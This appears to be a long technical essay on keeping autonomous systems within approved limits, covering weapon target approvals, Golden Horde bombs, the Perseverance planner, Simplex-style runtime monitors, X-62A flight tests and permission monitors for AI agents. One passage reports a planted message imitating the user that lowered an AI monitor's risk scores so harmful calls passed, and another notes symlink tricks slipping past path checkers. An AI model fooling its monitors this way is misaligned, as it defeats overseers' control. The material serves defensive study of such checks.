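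The criterion helps by separating the facts the commander relied on. One was that these tanks belonged to the enemy, which is still true after they scatter. Another was that the drones could recognize the tanks by their formation. Once the tanks separate, a drone that finds one behind a barn can recognize only that it belongs to the class of tanks, not that it is one of these tanks. There may also be a family in the barn, and the commander may have relied on the tanks being in open country.

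Suppose the search area contains the formation's ten tanks, two friendly tanks, two tanks from another enemy unit and a wreck. A drone that picks one of these 15 objects at random has a 67% chance of picking a tank from the formation and a 13% chance of picking a friendly one. A smaller search area might exclude some of the other five objects, but it would not help the drone tell the remaining objects apart.

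If sensors had tracked every tank without a break, the drones would still know which ten the commander had approved, but each drone would have to check the surroundings for civilians or ask. If eight of the tanks stayed together while two drove off, the approval would still cover the eight, provided nothing else had joined them.

A commander might object that very few civilians drive tanks, so a mistake would probably hit another lawful target. This is a good argument for approving a wider attack in advance, such as one on any enemy tank in a given valley for the next 30 minutes. But a weapon intended for such an attack is autonomous under the directive, and would normally need senior review before being fielded. The swarm doesn't gain that approval in flight just because its targets have moved.

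The directive's safety rules might not prevent this problem. They are meant to prevent an "unintended engagement", an attack on people or objects that commanders or operators did not intend as targets of US military operations. A tank from another enemy unit may well be an intended target of those operations in general, even though nobody selected it for this attack.

### A lost link and a better target

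By this criterion, a commander's approval still holds after a weapon loses its radio link unless the commander relied on being able to call the weapon back. Losing the link does not affect the approval of a missile that nobody could recall anyway, but the approval lapses if the commander accepted a risky target because an operator would be watching.

Some manufacturers design weapons to act more autonomously when they lose their link to the operator. Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Saying "AI"*, describe systems whose autonomy takes over when jamming interrupts human control, so that they can still complete the mission. One Ukrainian company, TAF Drones, sells a "Last Mile module" for this purpose. Under the criterion, such a weapon may continue toward a target that an operator has already selected if the other facts still hold, but it may choose a new target only if someone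 approved that response to jamming beforehand. Without this requirement, an enemy could expand the weapon's authority by jamming it.

Drones in a swarm can also lose contact with one another, which Wood and colleagues consider a central concern when the drones carry weapons. A disconnected drone receives no report if another has already destroyed its target. AI agents have a similar problem. In Zhou and Zhang's example, a user approves one purchase, and the agent delegates the task to two others that may each buy one item. Both obey their limit, but together they buy two. A disconnected drone should therefore keep only the targets that the swarm reserved for it before it lost contact.

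Suppose a munition on its way to attack an approved target, a truck, detects a missile launcher, which is worth far more to the enemy. The approval does not extend to the launcher, because nobody has checked what is beside it, whether it is a decoy or whether another unit is already attacking it. The munition should report the launcher and continue toward the truck unless its operator redirects it. The launcher may escape before the operator answers. If commanders find that risk too high, they can approve a ranked list of targets before launch, roughly as the US Air Force did with its Golden Horde bombs.

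### Golden Horde: choosing from a playbook

The Air Force announced Golden Horde in 2019 as one of its Vanguard programs, which test new technologies with prototypes. The Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) fitted Small Diameter Bombs, a type of guided glide bomb, with radios, a seeker that detects GPS jammers, and a processor that lets the bombs coordinate.

AFRL's *Golden Horde Colosseum* explains that the bombs drew their tactics from a playbook that mission planners had loaded beforehand. The "plays" in it were coordinated behaviors that the swarm could switch on or off when certain conditions were met. Rules of engagement, also loaded beforehand, set out which options were acceptable and what the bombs should do if they found none.

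In the first flight test, on December 15, 2020, an F-16 released two bombs, which detected a GPS jammer. According to AFRL (2021), they checked their rules, determined that the jammer was not a top-priority target and identified two targets that were. Target selection worked, but someone had loaded the wrong software, so the guidance commands never reached the navigation system. The fallback worked, and both bombs hit a failsafe location instead. In a war, planners would also need to know that the failsafe location was still empty.

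AFRL fixed the software and dropped four bombs on February 19, 2021. AFRL reported that the bombs identified a "pop-up" target, divided several targets among themselves and struck in a coordinated sequence. On May 25, two F-16s released six bombs over White Sands Missile Range in New Mexico. This time a ground station sent the swarm a new high-priority target, according to AFRL (2021). Two bombs hit a single location together, and two others made a synchronized attack on separate targets.

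The bombs therefore changed timing and allocation by themselves, but the most important substitution in the final test came from outside the swarm. The role of people in the pop-up case is less clear. AFRL has given two reasons for calling the weapons semi-autonomous. One is that they follow preset rules and use only approved plays, which is not enough under the directive because a radar-hunting Harpy also follows preset rules. The other is that they attack only targets or specific target groups that a person selected during mission planning, which matches the directive's definition. But AFRL did not explain whether anyone had selected the pop-up target before the bombs found it.

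Janes reported that the system "cannot violate" its rules of engagement. That describes the design, but three flight tests, one of which failed because of a loading error, can't establish that it is true of the finished weapon.

Golden Horde had not produced a finished weapon. The Air Force had already canceled plans for a collaborative decoy that would have flown alongside the bombs. In June 2021 General Arnold Bunch said that Golden Horde would not yet become a program of record (a regular budgeted acquisition program), and the bombs themselves would not enter service, according to Defense News' *US Air Force completes tests of swarming munitions*. Work moved to the Colosseum, a largely simulated environment for testing such weapons more cheaply. Defense Daily's *No Plans to Add New Vanguards in Short Term, AFRL Commander Says* names six companies that AFRL chose to compete there, including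 Lockheed Martin and Shield AI. Defense Daily also reported that the Air Force later planned to end the Vanguard and move its technology into other programs, including the drones that will fly beside crewed fighters.

### Perseverance: rescheduling on Mars

The Perseverance rover has used bounded discretion far more often than Golden Horde did. Its operators can contact it only at certain times, so they send instructions for one or more Martian days (sols) at a time. They used to give each activity a fixed start time and a generous duration. *Onboard Planning for the Mars 2020 Perseverance Rover* (Gaines, Chien and colleagues, 2022) cites a study of the earlier Curiosity rover in which activities finished more than 20% early on average. The rover then stayed awake, using energy, until the next start time.

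Since October 5, 2023, an onboard planner has adjusted the rover's schedule. It goes through activities one at a time in order of priority. For each, it finds the times that satisfy the operators' constraints, then checks whether the rover has enough energy and can warm up the necessary motors or instruments. If everything fits, the planner places the activity and doesn't move it again during that round. This method can miss a better schedule, but it keeps the calculation short enough for the rover's slow computer.

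The planner starts a new round of planning when, for example, the rover wakes up, an activity fails, or an activity ends much earlier or later than expected. *Mars 2020 Simple Planner Trusted Autonomy on Mars* (Reich and Chien, 2025) reports between 5 and 55 rounds per sol, averaging about 16. Between rounds, a simpler program can move start times slightly without recalculating the whole schedule.

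JPL expanded the planner's authority in stages, an approach that *Mars 2020 Simple Planner Operations Rollout* (Waldram, 2025) describes as "crawl, walk, run". In the first trial on Mars, the planner controlled the rover for about 30 minutes and ran only dummy activities. When regular use began, it could stretch or compress the schedule but had to keep activities in order. Later it could also reorder them within constraints, start drives early and add optional activities that scientists had approved for when there was spare energy. Operators don't plan drives that would take the battery below 40% charge.

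Waldram told the scientists that the planner could adjust times, but that they controlled the content. According to Hazelrig and colleagues, the team does not allow plans with different possible outcomes for a sol, so nobody will expect a drive and discover the next day that the rover drilled a rock instead. The rover's software can do more than its operators permit. For instance, it can choose among preset versions of an activity that use different amounts of energy, but JPL left this feature off because the benefit did not justify the work of testing it and preparing operators to use it.

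Even changes in timing can affect conditions that people rely on. SHERLOC, an instrument that analyzes rocks, works within a narrow temperature range, and Waldram warns that it tolerates flexible heating poorly. The operators also learned that about nine times out of ten the planner would start an activity as early as they allowed, even when a later start would save energy. Anyone who approves a window should therefore be willing to accept a start at any time in it, not just one near the middle.

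By September 25, 2025, the planner had carried out 384 plans over 656 sols, with 10,688 rounds of scheduling, according to *Trusted AI on Mars* (Chien, 2025). In an informal analysis of more than 300 sols, 96% of optional activities ran successfully. One optional activity, filming dust devils, ran two hours earlier than planned, at a better time for seeing them. By March 2025, the new method accounted for 25 of the mission's 159 anomaly reports since October 2023, including six about failed activities. The team did not return to the old method because of any of these anomalies, but still used it for software updates and while the sun blocked communication with Mars.

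These figures come from the engineers who built and run the planner, but two years of routine use on such an expensive rover is strong evidence that the arrangement works there. That evidence applies only partly to weapons. Mars has no civilians and no enemy trying to deceive the rover, and scientists can often repeat a failed observation on another sol. The rover's operators also review what happened before they send the next plan, but a later plan can't undo a bomb strike.

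### The four kinds of limit compared

Golden Horde combined preset targets with rules of engagement, and most real systems need more than one kind of limit:

| | Engagement zone | Geofence | Rules of engagement as software | Permission system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What it restricts | Where, when and against what a weapon may use force | Where a vehicle may go | Which responses, including force, a situation permits | Which tool calls an agent may make |
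| Who sets it | The commander, within law and policy | An aviation authority, manufacturer or operator | A military authority writes the rules; programmers and crews choose the numbers | The user, the employer or the owner of a service |
| When the system checks it | Before it commits to an attack | Continuously during the trip | When it detects a possible threat or proposes an action | Usually before each tool call |
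| What happens at the edge | The weapon breaks off, asks, or ends its flight | The vehicle warns its operator, stops, turns back or lands | The system holds fire or asks, though some defensive modes fire unless a person intervenes | The agent gets an error message or waits for approval |
| What it cannot express | Whether this particular attack would harm too many civilians | What the vehicle does while inside the fence | Judgments that nobody has reduced to measurements, such as "excessive" harm | The combined effect of permitted calls, unless it tracks their history |

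None of the four limits directly restricts the goal. A drone can stop looking for a hiker and film sunbathers without leaving its geofence, and an agent told to count errors can correct them with tools it is permitted to use. The limits also do not normally include the reasons for an approval. A weapon may have a 40-minute time window because a reconnaissance photo goes out of date, but it is given only the window, which stays open even if the photo turns out to be wrong after five minutes.

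Designers can require each action to satisfy several limits at once. But the limits may then leave no permitted fallback, for example if a geofence bars a drone from leaving an area where another rule bars it from staying.

### A specification for a search drone

Suppose a rescue team sends two unarmed quadcopters to look for a missing hiker in a wood 2 km long and 2 km wide. The coordinator approves the search from 2:00 to 4:00 p.m., relying on these facts:

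- the rescue helicopter is on the ground, according to a radio message no more than two minutes old;
- the wind is below 10 m/s, and each drone knows its position to within 5 m;
- volunteers are keeping three clearings free for landing;
- nobody has reported the hiker outside the wood.

The geofence follows the edge of the wood and excludes a campsite, and the drones brake early enough not to cross it.

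| What changes | Allowed | Ask first | Forbidden | If nobody answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Route | Any path inside the fence, 40 to 100 m above the ground | Going below 40 m for a closer look | Flying over the campsite | Take pictures from 40 m |
| Timing | Searching squares in any order until 3:50 | Starting a new square after 3:50 | Searching after 4:00 | Go to a clearing and land |
| Sensor use | Switching between the ordinary and heat cameras | Using the microphone to listen for shouts | Collecting phone signals | Use only the cameras |
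| Allocation | Swapping unsearched squares, with one drone per square | Skipping a square | Giving a square to a drone outside the mission | Mark the square as unsearched and continue |
| Substitution of a target | Checking any heat source for up to two minutes | Following a person who might be the hiker | Following someone the coordinator has ruled out | Save the position and resume the search |
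| Class of target | Reporting a backpack or tent | Looking for a second missing person | Looking for a crime suspect | Keep looking for the hiker |
| Goal | Hovering near the hiker and sending the position | Guiding rescuers through the wood | Any task unrelated to the rescue | Keep hovering until it is time to land |
| Limits | Tightening them, such as by slowing down in gusts | Extending the area or time, which also needs the aviation authority's consent | Widening a limit without approval, or turning off the log | Keep the existing limits |

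The main fallback is to fly to the nearest clearing and land. A drone does this when a fact on the list no longer holds, or when its battery is down to the energy needed for that trip plus a reserve of 20% of a full charge. If it can no longer determine its position, it descends slowly and uses its downward camera to steer away from people. It may land in a tree, which is acceptable because the team can replace a drone.

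A lost radio link is a good test of this specification. After two minutes without a message, a drone can't confirm that the helicopter is still on the ground, so it has to land even if everything else is working. But hills block radio signals, and a hiker might fall in a ravine with no reception. The coordinator could instead keep the helicopter at least 200 m above the ground until both drones have reported landing. The drones could then search without a link, because the approval would rely on separate altitudes instead of recent messages. A drone that found the hiker would have to fly back into radio range to report it.

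### A specification for a data migration

Now suppose a software agent has to copy two million customer orders from a shop's old database to a new one. The shop stops taking orders at 2:00 a.m. and reopens at 4:00. The engineer in charge relies on these facts:

- someone has tested the 1:00 a.m. backup by restoring it;
- the number of orders is within 1% of two million;
- no other program is changing either database;
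- the new database is in the same country and has the same access rules;
- the approved mapping, which shows where each old field goes in the new database, is complete.

| What changes | Allowed | Ask first | Forbidden | If nobody answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Route | Changing the batch size or using another approved copying tool | Sending data through a new service | Copying data to public or personal storage | Use the approved tools or stop |
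| Timing | Pausing and resuming the copy until 3:10 | Copying after 3:10 | Switching the shop to the new database | Stop copying at 3:10 |
| Sensor use | Reading order counts, error logs and checksums, which are short codes for comparing data | Viewing up to 20 orders with names hidden, to diagnose an error | Reading passwords or card numbers | Set the failed batch aside |
| Allocation | Dividing batches among up to four helper agents | Adding more helpers | Giving a helper more access than the agent has | Continue with four |
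| Substitution of a target | Nothing, because table names must match the mapping exactly | Using a table that someone has renamed | Writing to any other database | Skip the table and report it |
| Class of target | Copying every order type in the mapping | Converting an order type that the mapping omits | Copying employee records | Leave those orders out and list them |
| Goal | Copying the orders and checking the copies | Correcting mistakes in the orders | Deleting anything from the old database | Copy the mistakes unchanged and list them |
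| Limits | Tightening them, such as by using smaller batches | Requesting one more permission for a stated time | Changing its own permissions, monitoring or log | Keep the existing limits |

As a fallback, the agent starts no new batches, waits for the current ones to finish or time out, and sends the engineer a list of what it has copied and checked. The shop then reopens with the old database, which is still complete. This is much easier than landing a drone, but it works only until the shop switches to the new database. Once customers place orders there, going back would lose those orders unless someone copied them to the old database first. A person should give the command to switch, even if the switch takes only one command.

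The agent should also ask while an answer can still help. At 500 orders a second, the copy takes 67 minutes and finishes at 3:07. A 20-minute check then ends at 3:27, before the engineer decides at 3:30 whether to switch. If the agent manages only 300 a second, it will finish at 3:51. It can work this out by 2:10, when it has copied 180,000 orders instead of 300,000. If adding helpers up to the limit of four doesn't fix the problem, asking at 2:10 gives the engineer an hour to respond before copying has to stop at 3:10, while asking at 3:09 leaves only a minute.

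After a timeout, an agent may not know whether a batch arrived. Zhou and Zhang point out that if the agent then splits the request or switches tools, the receiving service may not recognize it as a repeat. Each batch therefore keeps the same number through every attempt, and if the agent splits a batch, the pieces carry the original number too. Before retrying, the agent checks which orders are already in the new database. If it can't find out, it marks the batch as unknown and leaves it for the engineer. Helpers take batches from a shared list that lets only one of them claim each batch.

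Halfway through, the agent might discover 300 orders with the wrong sales tax. Even if it has the access to correct them, it should copy the wrong amounts as they are and list the order numbers so that someone in accounting can look at them in the morning. The engineer relied on the copies matching the originals, because the final check compares the two databases. If the agent corrected the orders, that check would fail, and if it adjusted the check as well, the check would be worthless.

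## Software that checks each action, and what can be proved about it

To enforce specifications like those for the search drone and the migration agent, engineers often put a runtime monitor between the planner and the machine and try to prove that the monitor stops forbidden actions. NASA's ICAROUS uses such a monitor to check each maneuver that its unverified optimizer picks. Engineers do this more often than they try to prove that the planner never proposes a forbidden action, because a planner built on a neural network may have billions of adjustable numbers, and its makers may replace it every few months.

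A monitor is easier to verify than a planner because it does less. A delivery robot's planner has to find a good route, save energy and arrive on time, while its monitor only has to determine whether the next move is safe. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, point out that verifying the monitor gets no harder as the planner grows more complex, and engineers don't have to verify it again when they change the planner. Flight tests alone could hardly provide the same assurance. Commercial aviation aims to keep the worst failures below one in a billion flight hours, and a single aircraft would take about 114,000 years to fly that many hours.

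The untrusted planner can also be a person. In May 2016 a student pilot over Arizona passed out while turning an F-16 at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The jet fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. Then its Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which contains no machine learning, rolled the wings level and pulled up, less than 3,000 feet above the ground. By 2023 the system had saved 13 pilots, according to *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023).

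### The Simplex design

Auto GCAS is an example of the Simplex architecture, which engineers first proposed for trying out new controllers on dangerous equipment, according to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025). It has three parts:

- an untrusted controller, which normally runs the machine;
- a simpler, trusted backup controller, which can keep the machine safe but may do little else;
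- a monitor, which decides which of the two is in control.

The monitor has to switch to the backup before the machine reaches its limit, while the backup can still prevent a violation. Let L be the set of states that respect the limit, and R the smaller set of states from which the backup can keep the machine inside L from then on. *Certified Control* (2021) calls R the recovery region.

Suppose a driverless car is 30 m from a wall, moving at 20 m/s (45 mph), and can brake at 8 m/s². It needs 20² / (2 × 8) = 25 m to stop, so it is in R. If it were 20 m from the wall at that speed, it would still be in L because it had not hit anything, but outside R because no command could prevent the crash.

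Ten times a second, the monitor computes where the controller's next command would take the car. If the result is in R, the monitor sends the command to the car. If not, it sends the backup's command to brake fully. Suppose the controller keeps commanding an acceleration of 3 m/s². The first command would put the car 28.0 m from the wall, where it would need 25.8 m to stop, so the monitor allows it. The second would put the car 25.9 m from the wall, where it would need 26.5 m, so the monitor brakes instead, and the car stops about 2 m from the wall.

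The proof of safety is short. The car starts in R. At each step, the monitor either passes a command that leads to another state in R or uses the backup, which by definition keeps the car in R. The car is therefore still in R after any number of steps. Since every state in R is also in L, the car never hits the wall. Mathematicians call a set that a system never leaves once inside "forward invariant". The proof doesn't depend on how the controller behaves, so it holds whether the commands come from a neural network, a drunk driver or an attacker.

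Engineers don't always have to verify the backup beforehand. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) uses runtime checks instead, so even the backup can be a neural network. Hobbs and colleagues explain that the backup proposes a whole path to safety and the monitor checks it. If the backup later fails to find a new path that passes, the machine follows the last one that did.

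### Where the proof can fail

The proof depends on four assumptions about the world. In every row of the table except the first, the car begins braking as in the example, at 20.3 m/s when its software estimates that it is 28 m from the wall.

| Assumption | How it can fail | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Every command passes through the monitor | A remote-driving link sends commands straight to the motor | The car can hit the wall at any speed |
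| The sensors are accurate enough | The distance sensor reads 5 m too far | The car hits the wall at 6.7 m/s (15 mph) |
| The backup works | The road is wet, and the car brakes at only 5 m/s² | The car hits the wall at 11.5 m/s (26 mph) |
| The written limit is the intended one | The limit mentions only the wall, and a person is standing 4 m in front of it | The car hits the person at 5.3 m/s (12 mph), then stops before the wall |

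The car must also start in R. If someone turns the monitor on when the car is already 20 m from the wall and moving at 20 m/s, the proof doesn't apply.

Designers can allow for poor sensors and weak brakes by planning for the worst case. If they assume a distance error of up to 5 m and braking of only 5 m/s², the car's highest safe speed at 30 m falls from 21.9 m/s to 15.8 m/s (49 to 35 mph), and the car must keep to the lower speed on dry days too. A safety margin does not help when commands bypass the monitor, and it does not reliably correct a limit that leaves out the person.

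Limits can also conflict. Hobbs and colleagues describe an aircraft that is about to hit the ground and cross a geofence at the same time. If separate monitors handle the two dangers, the aircraft may cross the fence while avoiding the ground. The designers would have to compute R for both limits together, and it may be much smaller than R for either limit alone.

Engineers sometimes deliberately give up part of the guarantee. The requirements for Auto GCAS were, in order of priority, to do no harm, not to interfere, and to prevent collisions. The system stays off during landings and when a part it depends on has failed, because a faulty navigation unit could make it roll the aircraft upside down and pull toward the ground. Pilots can also turn it off. One pilot told researchers that a single false activation would probably lead pilots to do so, leaving them with no protection.

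### The aviation standard

*Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (F3269, 2021), from the private standards organization ASTM International, applies the Simplex idea to uncrewed aircraft. It covers any "complex function" that has not gone through accepted aviation design checks, such as a learned autopilot or a part from the car industry. Four trusted components surround this function. An input manager checks incoming data, a safety monitor detects misbehavior, a recovery function acts as the backup, and a switch connects one source of commands at a time.

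The input manager addresses the assumption about sensing. It rejects impossible values, such as a compass heading of 400 degrees, and checks whether separate measurements are consistent. It can miss plausible errors, such as a distance that is 5 m too long, if it has no other source to compare.

ASTM requires designers to set two limits. Crossing the inner one, the trigger threshold, activates the recovery function. Crossing the outer one, the predefined bounds, counts as a failure of the whole safety system. The gap between them has to be wide enough to allow for every delay from the sensor reading to the end of the recovery, so designers must quantify each one.

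The standard also defines where the protection applies:

coverage = (states where the monitors can detect trouble) ∩ (states where a recovery function works)

For example, a drone's monitor may detect hills only in mapped areas, and its recovery climb may work only above 15 m/s. The safety system then covers only flight that meets both conditions, and the designer must ensure that operators use it only then.

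Designers derive detailed requirements from F3269 and must then show that their own system meets them. Using the standard does not by itself certify an aircraft. The standard also does not cover the integration of hardware and software, where a correct monitor can still be connected to the wrong wire.

### Learned pilots in the X-62A

The X-62A is a modified F-16 that the US Air Force Test Pilot School uses to test flight software. Learned agents first flew it in December 2022, according to *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023) by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Kohler (2024) reports in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* that in 2023 the agents flew practice dogfights against F-16s flown by human pilots, coming as close as 2,000 feet at 1,200 mph.

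A system of "safety trips" from the late 1990s monitored more than 200 limits on the jet, according to The Air Current. When the jet approached a limit, a trip disconnected the experimental controller, stabilized the jet and gave control to a safety pilot on board. Because the trips don't depend on how the controller works, the team could update it and fly it again within hours, an official told AFRL.

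The safety pilots never had to use their own switch to disengage the AI during the dogfights. Kohler counts 21 test flights in total, while Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications* reports 21 flights before the dogfights began. Neither account gives the number of automatic trips, so outsiders can't tell how often the agents stayed within the limits by themselves and how often the trips stopped them.

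The trips kept the aircraft flyable, but the agents also had to observe combat training rules, weapons engagement zones and clear avenues of fire. According to a Defense Department update quoted by DefenseScoop (2024), the team trained and tested the agents to comply with these "in advance of formal verification methods", so the evidence for compliance came from training and tests rather than a proof. In April 2024 the school's commandant said there was still no pathway to certify an aircraft controlled by machine learning, according to Breaking Defense (2024).

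In September 2024 the X-62A tested a monitor with a mathematical guarantee, but this time a human pilot was flying. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, describe a filter called Guardrails that blends two commands instead of switching between them:

command = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × backup's command

When the jet is far from a limit, λ is close to 0 and the pilot has control. It rises to 1 at the edge of the recoverable set, where the backup takes over and flies a level turn. Pilots tried to break the limits in 14 tests over five flights. The jet stayed within its geofence and its altitude limits of 18,700 and 22,700 feet.

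The jet exceeded its acceleration limit by fractions of a g. Guardrails never commanded more than 4 g, but the jet overshot the command because its real controls behave in a more complicated way than the simple model used in the software and the proof. Singletary and colleagues still count all 14 tests as successes, and the excess was too small to endanger anyone, but it violated the written limit. A larger margin or a better model could prevent this.

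*Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) combined this type of filter with a neural-network controller, but only in a simulation of the X-62A. The real jet has since flown 27 autonomous intercepts over eight flights with an AI agent on board, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Edwards AFB upgrades X-62 VISTA into open autonomy testbed*.

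### Checks at the tool call

In an AI agent, the language model is the untrusted controller, and a permission system can serve as the monitor. David and colleagues' contract for a security-testing agent checks each request against the agent's history. They use much the same argument as for the car to prove that the history always satisfies the contract, even if an attacker has taken over the model. An empty history breaks no rule, each action that the monitor allows keeps the history within the contract, and each refusal leaves the history unchanged.

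If an agent can safely stop after any request, as a web-testing agent can, the checker can refuse a request instead of relying on the backup, which makes the proof much simpler. The migration agent can't safely stop once customers have started placing orders in the new database.

Other researchers have developed constraint languages for writing the rules. *Trust Is Not a Score* (Zabolotnii, 2026) describes one called Progent, whose rules refer to tool names and arguments. A rule for the invoice task might allow the email tool only if every recipient's address ends in the company's domain. An ordinary program checks each call, so enforcement is deterministic.

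A second model can judge limits that are too vague for such rules, but an attacker may be able to influence it through the text it reads. Zabolotnii cites a test of a monitor that stopped every call it scored at 3 or more out of 10 for risk. A planted message imitating the user lowered a harmful action's average score from 8.1 to 3.7, and in 12 of 30 runs the score fell below 3.

### Promises with a probability

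When a limit depends on a fallible judgment, a contract can guarantee only that the agent will comply with some probability. "Never email salary data" is such a limit, because the monitor needs a classifier to recognize paraphrased salaries. If the agent tries to email salary data in one run out of 200, and the classifier misses 10% of these attempts, about one run in 2,000 will break the rule.

The contract has to state whether its probability applies to each call or to a whole run. Suppose each call has a 99.9% chance of complying, independently of the others. The chance that all calls in a run of 1,000 comply is then 37% (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰). To raise that chance to 99%, the agent could break the rule in no more than about one call in 100,000.

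A stated probability also holds only under certain conditions. A classifier that misses 10% of leaks in ordinary office email may miss nearly all of them once an attacker finds a wording it doesn't recognize and reuses it in every message. The errors are then no longer independent. A fixed rule against all outside email doesn't have this weakness, so a company might reasonably use one for its payroll agent and accept a probabilistic guarantee for an agent that schedules meetings.

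### Vetoing a call when its evidence is stale

A call can also satisfy every rule but rest on outdated information. In Zabolotnii's example, an agent preparing a medication order may have permission to write it and may form the call correctly, but the patient's medication list may have changed since the agent read it.

Zabolotnii proposes a "runtime assurance contract" that requires a set of checks, called gates, before each consequential action. The gates check whether the action is within bounds, whether the information is fresh and traceable, whether the component is allowed to do the task, and whether a qualified reviewer is available if the task needs one. The agent may act only if every applicable gate passes, and an unknown result counts as a failure.

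If the medication list is stale, the agent must refresh it and then get a clinician's approval. That approval applies only to the versions the clinician saw, so if the list, the rules or the order changes afterward, the agent has to ask again. If no clinician can answer by the deadline, the agent defers or stops. These rules partly automate the criterion that an approval lapses when a fact behind it changes, but someone still has to choose which facts to track.

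Zabolotnii tested the idea mostly on coding agents, using invented cases. Planted faults included a write outside the permitted folder, a hidden password and a disabled software test. One method used for comparison added up weighted warnings and refused an action only when the total reached a threshold.

| Test | Runtime assurance contract | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 87 planted faults from the author's own set | Let through 7, then 0 after a fix | The score let through 80 at a vendor's example settings, but matched the contract when tuned |
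| 79 planted faults that another company's model wrote blind | Let through 35 | The tuned score let through the same 35 |
| 18 sequences in which information, rules or reviewers could change | Correct in all 18 | The same gates without a stored history were correct in 12 |
| 72 attempted actions in a code-merging task | Correct in all 72 | A separately written program with the same features was also correct in all 72 |

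At the vendor's settings, the score did badly because no single warning was large enough to reach the threshold. Zabolotnii proves that, with yes-or-no warnings, the score and the gates always agree if the threshold is no higher than the smallest weight. The gates therefore protect against a badly chosen threshold, but have no advantage over a score with a well-chosen one.

The 79 blind cases are the best test of how much the gates miss. Some of the 35 failures were debatable, such as obviously fake passwords. Excluding those, Zabolotnii found that the gates missed 16 of 62 faults their detectors should have caught, or about a quarter, and no rule for combining warnings can catch a fault that no detector flags.

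The 18 sequences, which are most relevant to stale evidence, show that the contract needs a record of which versions a person approved. But Zabolotnii wrote both the sequences and the correct answers, so the perfect result only confirms that the program follows its own specification. In the code-merging test, two separate sessions of the same AI model supplied the correct answers, and the contract did no better than an ordinary program with the same information. None of the tests involved a real deployment, so nobody yet knows how often the veto would prevent harm or needlessly delay a patient's medicine.

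### From a consistent policy to working software

A policy is consistent if its rules don't contradict one another and always leave at least one permitted action. Suppose one rule requires an agent to log every change before making it, and another forbids writing to the log during the nightly backup. Together they forbid all changes during the backup. A program can find this conflict before anyone runs the agent. But a policy can pass that check and still have no effect, because the agent's tools may never check actions against it.

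David and colleagues used Lean, a program that checks proofs, to verify that their monitor enforces any contract in their language. The proof is about a mathematical model of the monitor. To apply it to a real agent, engineers must also ensure four things that Lean did not check. The software's description of each action must be correct, and it must include every disclosure the contract is meant to control. Every action must reach the monitor before it happens, and a refused action must not be able to happen anyway.

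The first condition can be impossible to meet if the monitor is installed in the wrong place. The security firm's contract allows GET requests and forbids POST requests. A monitor in the operating system can detect that the agent is contacting a website, but if the connection is encrypted, it can't distinguish GET from POST requests. The monitor has to run somewhere that handles the request before encryption, such as in the tool itself.

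File names cause similar trouble. Suppose a policy lets an agent write only inside its project folder, and the checker tests whether each file's path begins with that folder's name. The folder may contain a symbolic link, a file name that redirects to another location, so a write that appears to stay inside the folder can change a file elsewhere. In Zabolotnii's tests, a simple checker that compared only the names let through all 12 attempts of this kind. Even a checker that follows the link can fail if another program changes the link after the check but before the write.

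Engineers can narrow the gap between model and software. NASA researchers proved one geofence test correct in its C code, including rounding errors. Even proven code depends on the operating system and other supporting software working correctly, as *S3A* (2012) notes about Simplex. Engineers can reduce this dependence by moving the monitor and the backup onto a separate chip, so that a crash or an attack on the main processor can't easily disable them. Permission systems for AI agents are much further behind, since none of the 21 proposals that Michael and Roesner surveyed included a proof of its enforcement code.

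Such narrow guarantees may still be the strongest available for military agents like those in the Pentagon's Agent Network. In *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026) conclude that the documented evidence can't support broad claims about how a whole system of agents will behave. They think it could support narrower claims, including that software will enforce particular constraints while the system runs, if the methods for showing this are mature.

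## Testing whether a system stays within its limits

A proof about a monitor applies only to a mathematical model, so testers still have to check whether the finished machine stays within its limits. They need to measure mission performance as well as violations, because a drone that never takes off would pass a test that only counted geofence violations. The Department of Defense's directive on autonomous weapons similarly defines minimizing failures as reducing unintended engagements to acceptable levels while still meeting mission objectives, and rules out reaching the lowest possible risk "by never engaging targets".

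### What to count

Each test case needs a correct response that someone has determined beforehand. The system should act alone, ask a person or refuse, and testers compare that with what it does:

| Correct response | The system acts | The system asks | The system refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act | Correct | Needless question | Needless refusal |
| Ask | Violation | Correct | Needless refusal |
| Refuse | Violation | Needless question | Correct |

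Testers also have to check the fallback through to its end. Landing is the correct response when the search drone loses contact with the coordinator, but the drone fails the test if it lands on the campsite.

Testers should report each type of error as a share of the cases in which that error was possible. Suppose a test contains 1,000 decisions, of which the system should make 900 alone, refer 80 to a person and refuse 20. A system that always acts alone could be right 90% of the time while breaking its limits in all 100 cases that it should have referred or refused. A system that refuses everything would never break its limits, but 980 of its refusals would be needless.

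Testers need their own record of what the system did. A drone that receives a false satellite signal logs the wrong position, so only an independent tracker will show that it has left its permitted area. If a runtime monitor is installed, testers should count the violations it blocks separately from those it misses. If the monitor has to stop the planner twenty times an hour, the system may have no recorded violations, but only the monitor is keeping it within its limits.

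### What a clean record supports

Suppose a system has the same chance p of a violation in every trial, and the trials are independent. The chance of n trials without a violation is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or about 3/n when n is large

| Trials without a violation | 95% upper bound on the violation rate |
|---|---|
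| 6 | 39% |
| 60 | 4.9% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01%, or 1 in 10,000 |

Three hundred trials without a violation are good evidence that the violation rate is below 1%, but weak evidence that it is much lower. A system that breaks its limits once in 200 trials on average has a 22% chance of getting through 300 without a violation. If testers see one violation in 300 trials, the upper bound on the rate rises to about 1.6%. If engineers then fix the software, the earlier trials tested a different system, so the count should normally start again.

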